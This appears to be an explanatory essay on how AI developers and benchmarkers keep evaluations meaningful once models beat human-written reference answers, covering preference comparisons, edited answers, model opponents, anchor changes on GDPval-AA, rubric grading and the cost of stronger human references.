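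Lechler and Balić tried the method on four good speech codecs, programs that compress speech, with two different anchors. With the poorer anchor, three of the four codecs' scores differed significantly from those in a standard test, and two codecs swapped ranks. None of the differences was significant with the better anchor. They therefore recommend choosing anchors close in quality to the systems being tested. But as codecs improve, following that advice means replacing the anchor that kept the scores comparable. The ITU also warns against using any additional anchors to rescale results between tests.

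## What developers use when human references lose

Once models beat the human-written references nearly every time, developers can pay people to compare or edit answers instead of writing them, use a model's answers as the references, have experts write criteria for a good answer, or hire better writers.

### Buying comparisons instead of answers

Meta made the first of these changes while training Llama 2, a family of open models. It paid people to write 27,540 example answers. It then compared 180 human-written answers with samples from the supervised baseline and found that the samples were often just as good (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Meta moved its effort to preference comparisons and collected more than a million.

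With only 180 answers checked, chance alone could put the model's share of wins anywhere from 43 to 57 percent, even if the two sides were evenly matched. But Touvron and colleagues had other reasons for the change. Annotators' writing varied a lot in quality, and a model that imitates it also learns from the worst answers. Such a model is also limited by how well the best annotators can write.

For each prompt, annotators chose between two model samples and said how much better their choice was, on a four-level scale. Unlike OpenAI's summarization project, Meta used this information in the reward model's loss:

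loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m),

where the margin m is larger for clearer preferences. If the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training pushes the two scores further apart when the annotator was sure. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the dataset grew.

Comparisons between model samples can't show whether the model is better than a person, because they have no outside reference point. They also work badly on prompts that the model usually gets wrong. If only 5 percent of its answers are correct, a pair of samples contains a correct one less than 10 percent of the time, and in the other pairs labelers can only choose between two wrong answers. On these prompts, a human-written answer is still valuable if the writer knows the subject.

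### Having people improve model answers

Meta partly brought human writing back for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators chose the better of two samples and then, for some prompts, improved it by editing it themselves or telling the model what to change. Meta trained the reward model on the resulting ranking, edited > chosen > rejected, which contains three comparisons instead of one.

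Editing takes less time than writing from scratch, and it can produce an answer better than either sample. The edited version also shares most of its wording with the original, which limits the source confound. But the annotator judged only the two original samples, so the ranking assumes that every edit is an improvement. Any sign of editing that the reward model can detect is also always in the winning answer. Under the earlier formula for an authorship bonus, no finite bonus is optimal for such a feature, so training keeps raising the bonus. To check whether edits help, developers could have other labelers compare a sample of edited and original answers without knowing which is which. With 400 pairs, they could estimate the share of harmful edits to within about 3 percentage points if the true share is 10 percent.

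OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tested whether experts can still improve a model's answers. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for scoring the next reply. Physicians also wrote replies of their own, some without AI and others starting from replies by OpenAI's models of September 2024 or April 2025.

Physicians working alone scored far below those who started from model replies. Physicians given the September 2024 replies improved on them, but by April 2025 the models had improved enough that physicians' edits no longer raised the score on average.

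The physicians may still have improved the replies in ways the scores missed. A language model did the scoring, and an edit that made a reply clearer or kinder would gain nothing unless a criterion covered it. Longer replies also have more chances to meet the criteria, which may have hurt physicians who wrote briefly. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis adjusts for length when it runs HealthBench and its newer companion, HealthBench Professional.

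Like WMT's corrected translations, edited answers are a poor anchor for human performance, and they improve whenever the model does. Developers can still learn from how often editing helps. If blind judges prefer the edited version only half the time, the editors are no longer giving the model better answers to learn from.

### Replacing the human opponent with a model

Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated that models would surpass GDPval's human answers. They list the test's lack of an upper limit as an advantage, because they "could replace our baseline with increasingly strong models over time".

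Chatbot tests already used another model's answers as the reference. AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge on 805 prompts, first compared every model with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and GPT-4 won about 95 percent of the time. The second version used the stronger GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, and GPT-4's win rate fell to about 24 percent. Arena-Hard made a similar change, from a March 2023 GPT-4 model to o3-mini for technical questions and Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing.

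A model opponent costs little and can answer any number of new prompts. Developers can also choose one of about the right strength, which keeps the comparisons informative. But a 24 percent win rate against GPT-4 Turbo doesn't measure how a model compares with people, and win rates against different opponents are on different scales.

### How GDPval-AA changed its anchor

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks, with LLM judges instead of experts. It reports Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points.

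| Period in 2026 | Fixed point | Judges | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | Apparently GPT-5.1 without reasoning, at 1000 | One Gemini model | 1890, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| From June | Human experts, at 1000 | Three models from different companies | 1818, Claude Fable 5 |
| Since version 2.1 (September–October) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 | Newer versions of the three | 1866, Claude Opus 5.5 |

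The first anchor appears to be GPT-5.1 without reasoning. In a copy of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* from June 3, it scores exactly 1000 with no margin of error, as one would expect of an anchor. A few other models also have no margin of error, but none of them scores 1000.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced the human anchor on June 16, in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1*. On the new scale, GPT-5.5 was rated 1531, which is 531 points above the experts and implies that it would win about 95.5 percent of comparisons with them. Claude Fable 5's rating of 1818 implies a win rate of 99.1 percent.

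These leads are much larger than the one in OpenAI's own results. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of comparisons there, which corresponds to a lead of at most 300 points, and less if ties count as half-wins. Artificial Analysis gives models different tools, which may have improved their work. Its judges may also rate machine-made work higher than people do, as LLM judges did with summaries. Calling both scales "relative to human experts" hides this difference.

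On September 4, Artificial Analysis changed the anchor again, this time to keep ratings "more stable as new models are added" (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.2*, 2026). The announcement doesn't name the new anchor, but version 2.1 of the test, introduced later that autumn, fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600.

An anchor far below the best models is likely to make their ratings unstable. After an initial round, Artificial Analysis mostly compares models with similar ratings, so few comparisons connect the best models directly to the human work. If new results change the estimated gap between the experts and the weaker models, the ratings of all the stronger models change too. On the scale in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the best model is only 266 points above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which implies that it would win about 82 percent of comparisons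 between the two.

Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from its main index in October but still runs it separately. A rating of 1866 now measures only how a model compares with other models, not with a professional.

### Linking an old scale to a new one

Comparing ratings from before and after a change of anchor requires models rated on both scales. The simplest method calculates the average change in rating across these linking models and adds it to every old rating.

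When GDPval-AA made human experts its anchor, two of its leading models fell by an average of 245 points, Claude Opus 4.8 from 1890 to 1638 and GPT-5.5 from 1769 to 1531. The experts' score of 1000 on the new scale therefore corresponds to about 1245 on the old one.

GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 1294 on the old scale, which would put it about 49 points ahead of the human experts, so it should beat them 57 percent of the time. But the expert judges in the original GDPval study preferred the human work to that of every model tested, including GPT-5.

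The link may be wrong because other things changed at the same time. Artificial Analysis brought in new judges, updated the software that models could use, and raised the step limit from 100 to 250. The calculation treats the whole drop as a change of scale. If the higher limit improved the two leading models' work, they fell by less than the change of scale alone would have caused, and the method places the experts too low on the old scale. That could wrongly put GPT-5 ahead of the experts.

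The two shifts differ by only 14 points, less than the margin of error of either old rating, but the link could still be inaccurate. Because the experts' rating is fixed, any error in it shifts all the models' ratings together. Adding more linking models would average out the errors in the models' ratings but not this shared error.

Errors also build up over several changes of anchor. If each change adds an independent standard error of 10 points, the standard error after four changes is 10 × √4 = 20 points. But if each change is measured 10 points too high for the same reason, such as judges who increasingly favor new models, the total error is 40 points, and collecting more data won't reduce it.

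Adding a constant works only if a point means the same on both scales. Version 2.1 of GDPval-AA changed this too, by adopting a model called Crowd-BT that allows for unreliable judges. In its standard form,

P(judge prefers A) = η σ(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − η) σ(s(B) − s(A)),

where s is an answer's strength and η is the probability that the judge reports the preference correctly. Suppose one model wins 90 percent of its comparisons with another. With a perfect judge, its lead is 382 points. If η is 0.95, some of its losses must be the judge's mistakes, and its estimated lead rises to 492 points, although the results haven't changed.

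Artificial Analysis reports that the order of the models stayed largely the same, but leads from before and after the change are not directly comparable. A better link would estimate both a shift and a stretch:

new rating = a × old rating + b.

Estimating a requires linking models whose scores are far apart. Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 121 points before the June change and by 107 after it, which gives an estimate of 107/121, or 0.88. But both gaps are so uncertain that the true value could easily be 1.

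Some tests freeze old ratings instead of revising them. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in January that the firm's index would keep each model's GDPval-AA rating from the time of evaluation. GPT-5.2 was then rated 1442, and Claude Opus 4.5 without extended thinking was rated 1403. By June, their leaderboard ratings were 1467 and 1419. Freezing keeps a published index from changing when ratings are revised, but it also preserves early mistakes, and models added in different months have ratings from different calculations.

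### Giving the judge criteria or an answer key

Experts can also write down what a good answer must contain and let a language model check each point. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long professional documents, has 1,275 such criteria across 100 tasks. The judge sees the task, the answer and one criterion at a time. The result doesn't depend on a comparison with another answer, so nobody has to replace an anchor when models improve.

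Scores depend on the scoring rule. GDP.pdf's main score counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion, and GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2 percent in September. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 92 percent of the time, independently, would score about 35 percent. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, the typical task has 55 criteria, and the same model would pass about 1 percent of tasks. A low score on such a test can therefore come from work that meets nearly all the criteria.

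Judging whether an answer meets one criterion is easier than comparing two whole answers. In the HealthBench study, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about whether a reply met a criterion roughly as well as physicians agreed with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader, which compares whole pieces of work, agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, 5 percentage points less than experts agreed with one another. The researchers still recommend human experts, and they don't provide automated grades for every task.

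A judge can agree with people on every criterion and still prefer the wrong answer overall if the criteria leave out something important. The legal AI company Harvey found that experts choosing between two thorough answers often decided based on whether an answer contained invented facts. A list of required points doesn't catch these, because an answer can include every point and also make a false statement that the list doesn't rule out. Harvey LAB-AA now has one model list possible invented facts and another check them against the case documents. If a serious one remains after the check, the task scores zero.

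Criteria also become less useful once the best models meet nearly all of them, and they measure qualities such as good layout only crudely. For AA-Briefcase, a test built around long business projects, Artificial Analysis checks facts against criteria and compares models directly on analysis and presentation. It then combines the results into one rating by treating the criteria results as if they were matches. This rating again needs an anchor, so Artificial Analysis fixes the score of GPT-5.5 (medium effort) at 1000.

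**Answer keys.** A judge can also use a human answer to check the model's answer, instead of choosing between the two. Each of the 80 questions in AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test, has an answer that a person wrote and the firm checked. The grader marks the model's answer right or wrong by comparing it with the human one. This works even if models write better than people, as long as the human answer is correct.

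Errors in the answer key still limit how high even the best models can score. If 3 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 97 percent. As models approach that limit, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Artificial Analysis corrected answer keys in two of its other tests in 2026.

A judge model can sometimes write its own reference answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 cases involving mathematics questions, often because errors in the answers misled it. When it first solved the problem itself and used that solution as a reference, it misjudged only 3. This works when the judge can solve the problem, so human-written references are most valuable for questions the judge would get wrong.

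Developers can also use criteria to train models on tasks whose results they can't check automatically. A judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the sum of the weights of those criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an answer meets the first and last, the reward is 0.7.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Language models wrote the criteria, using reference answers as a guide. On part of HealthBench, the trained policy scored up to 28 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that gave each answer an overall rating. The method did at least as well as using the reference answers directly to calculate the reward.

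HealthBench also scores answers by criteria, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well under that kind of grading. A stronger test would have physicians compare the two policies' answers without seeing the criteria. A policy trained on criteria for long enough may also learn to mention every likely point, much as one trained on comparisons can learn to write longer answers.

### Paying for stronger human references

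Developers who want to keep comparing models with human-written references can look for better references. In news summarization, using summaries by hired freelancers removed most of a model's lead, but the references they replaced were poor highlights from news websites. GDPval's references already come from experienced professionals, so there is less room to improve them.

Developers can have several people answer each prompt and keep the best answer. If the writers are equally good and the Bradley–Terry model extends to rankings of several answers, a language model's odds against the best of k answers are its odds against one answer divided by k. A language model that wins 95 percent of the time against a single writer has odds of 19 to 1. Against the best of five answers, its odds fall to 19 to 5, a win rate of 79 percent, and it would take 19 writers to bring the win rate down to 50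 percent.

Writing one new expert answer for each of GDPval's 220 public tasks would take 1,540 hours, at about seven hours per task. Writing five answers per task and finding the best through four comparisons, each taking an hour or more, would take at least 8,580 hours. At an assumed $60 an hour, the cost would rise from about $92,000 to about $515,000 or more.

To match GPT-5.5's June rating on GDPval-AA, a developer would need to collect about 21 expert attempts at every task and keep the best one. Matching Claude Fable 5 would take about 111. These numbers assume that experts would pick the same winners as the LLM judges. If part of the models' lead comes from the judges favoring machine-made work, having experts choose the best human attempt won't remove that part.

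Hiring one more skilled writer can be cheaper than hiring several ordinary ones. If a specialist beats a typical professional 80 percent of the time, or 4 to 1, one answer from the specialist is about as strong an opponent as the best of four typical answers. The specialist is then cheaper if the fee is less than four times the typical fee, and nobody has to choose the best of several attempts. But specialists who are that much better may not exist for every task. Giving the same writer more time helps only if lack of time caused the mistakes.

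### The case for keeping some human answers

A human answer remains a meaningful reference point when models change. An employer deciding whether to use a model wants to know how its work compares with an employee's, which a rating relative to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash doesn't show. Human answers also don't reflect the patterns of a single model. If every developer trains against the same model opponent, policies may learn to exploit its particular weaknesses without getting better at the task.

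The objections to human reference answers are mostly practical. Expert answers are expensive, comparisons with them provide little information about the best models, and newly written ones may contain undisclosed machine writing. Published tasks also become less useful as tests because developers can train on them. Partly for this reason, Artificial Analysis in September doubled the share of its index that comes from private test material to 40 percent. Keeping human answers private helps, but outsiders then can't check how good they are.

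Most of these objections apply to comparing human answers with the newest model's. A developer can instead compare the human answers with those of an older model of similar strength, then link that model to newer ones in one or more steps. The number of steps matters. Suppose a new model is 800 points above people, and the developer has 1,000 comparisons to divide equally among the steps.

| Models between people and the new one | Comparisons per step | Standard error of the total gap |
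|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 55 points |
| One | 500 | 38 points |
| Two | 333 | 43 points |
| Three | 250 | 51 points |

Comparing the two through one model halfway between them gives a clearly better estimate than comparing them directly. Adding more models in between makes each step easier to measure, but the errors of more steps then add up.

If LLM judges can compare models with one another cheaply, the developer can save the experts for comparing human answers with a model's. About 200 expert comparisons between the human answers and those of an evenly matched model would measure the gap with a standard error of 25 points. At a little over an hour each, these comparisons would take less time than writing one new answer to every GDPval task. If the developer saves both sets of answers and repeats the comparison each year, it can also use the results to detect labeler drift.

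The LLM judges still have to rank the models roughly as people would, or the upper steps will be wrong however well the experts measure the first. Experts could test this by judging some of the comparisons between models, which would require no new writing because both answers already exist.
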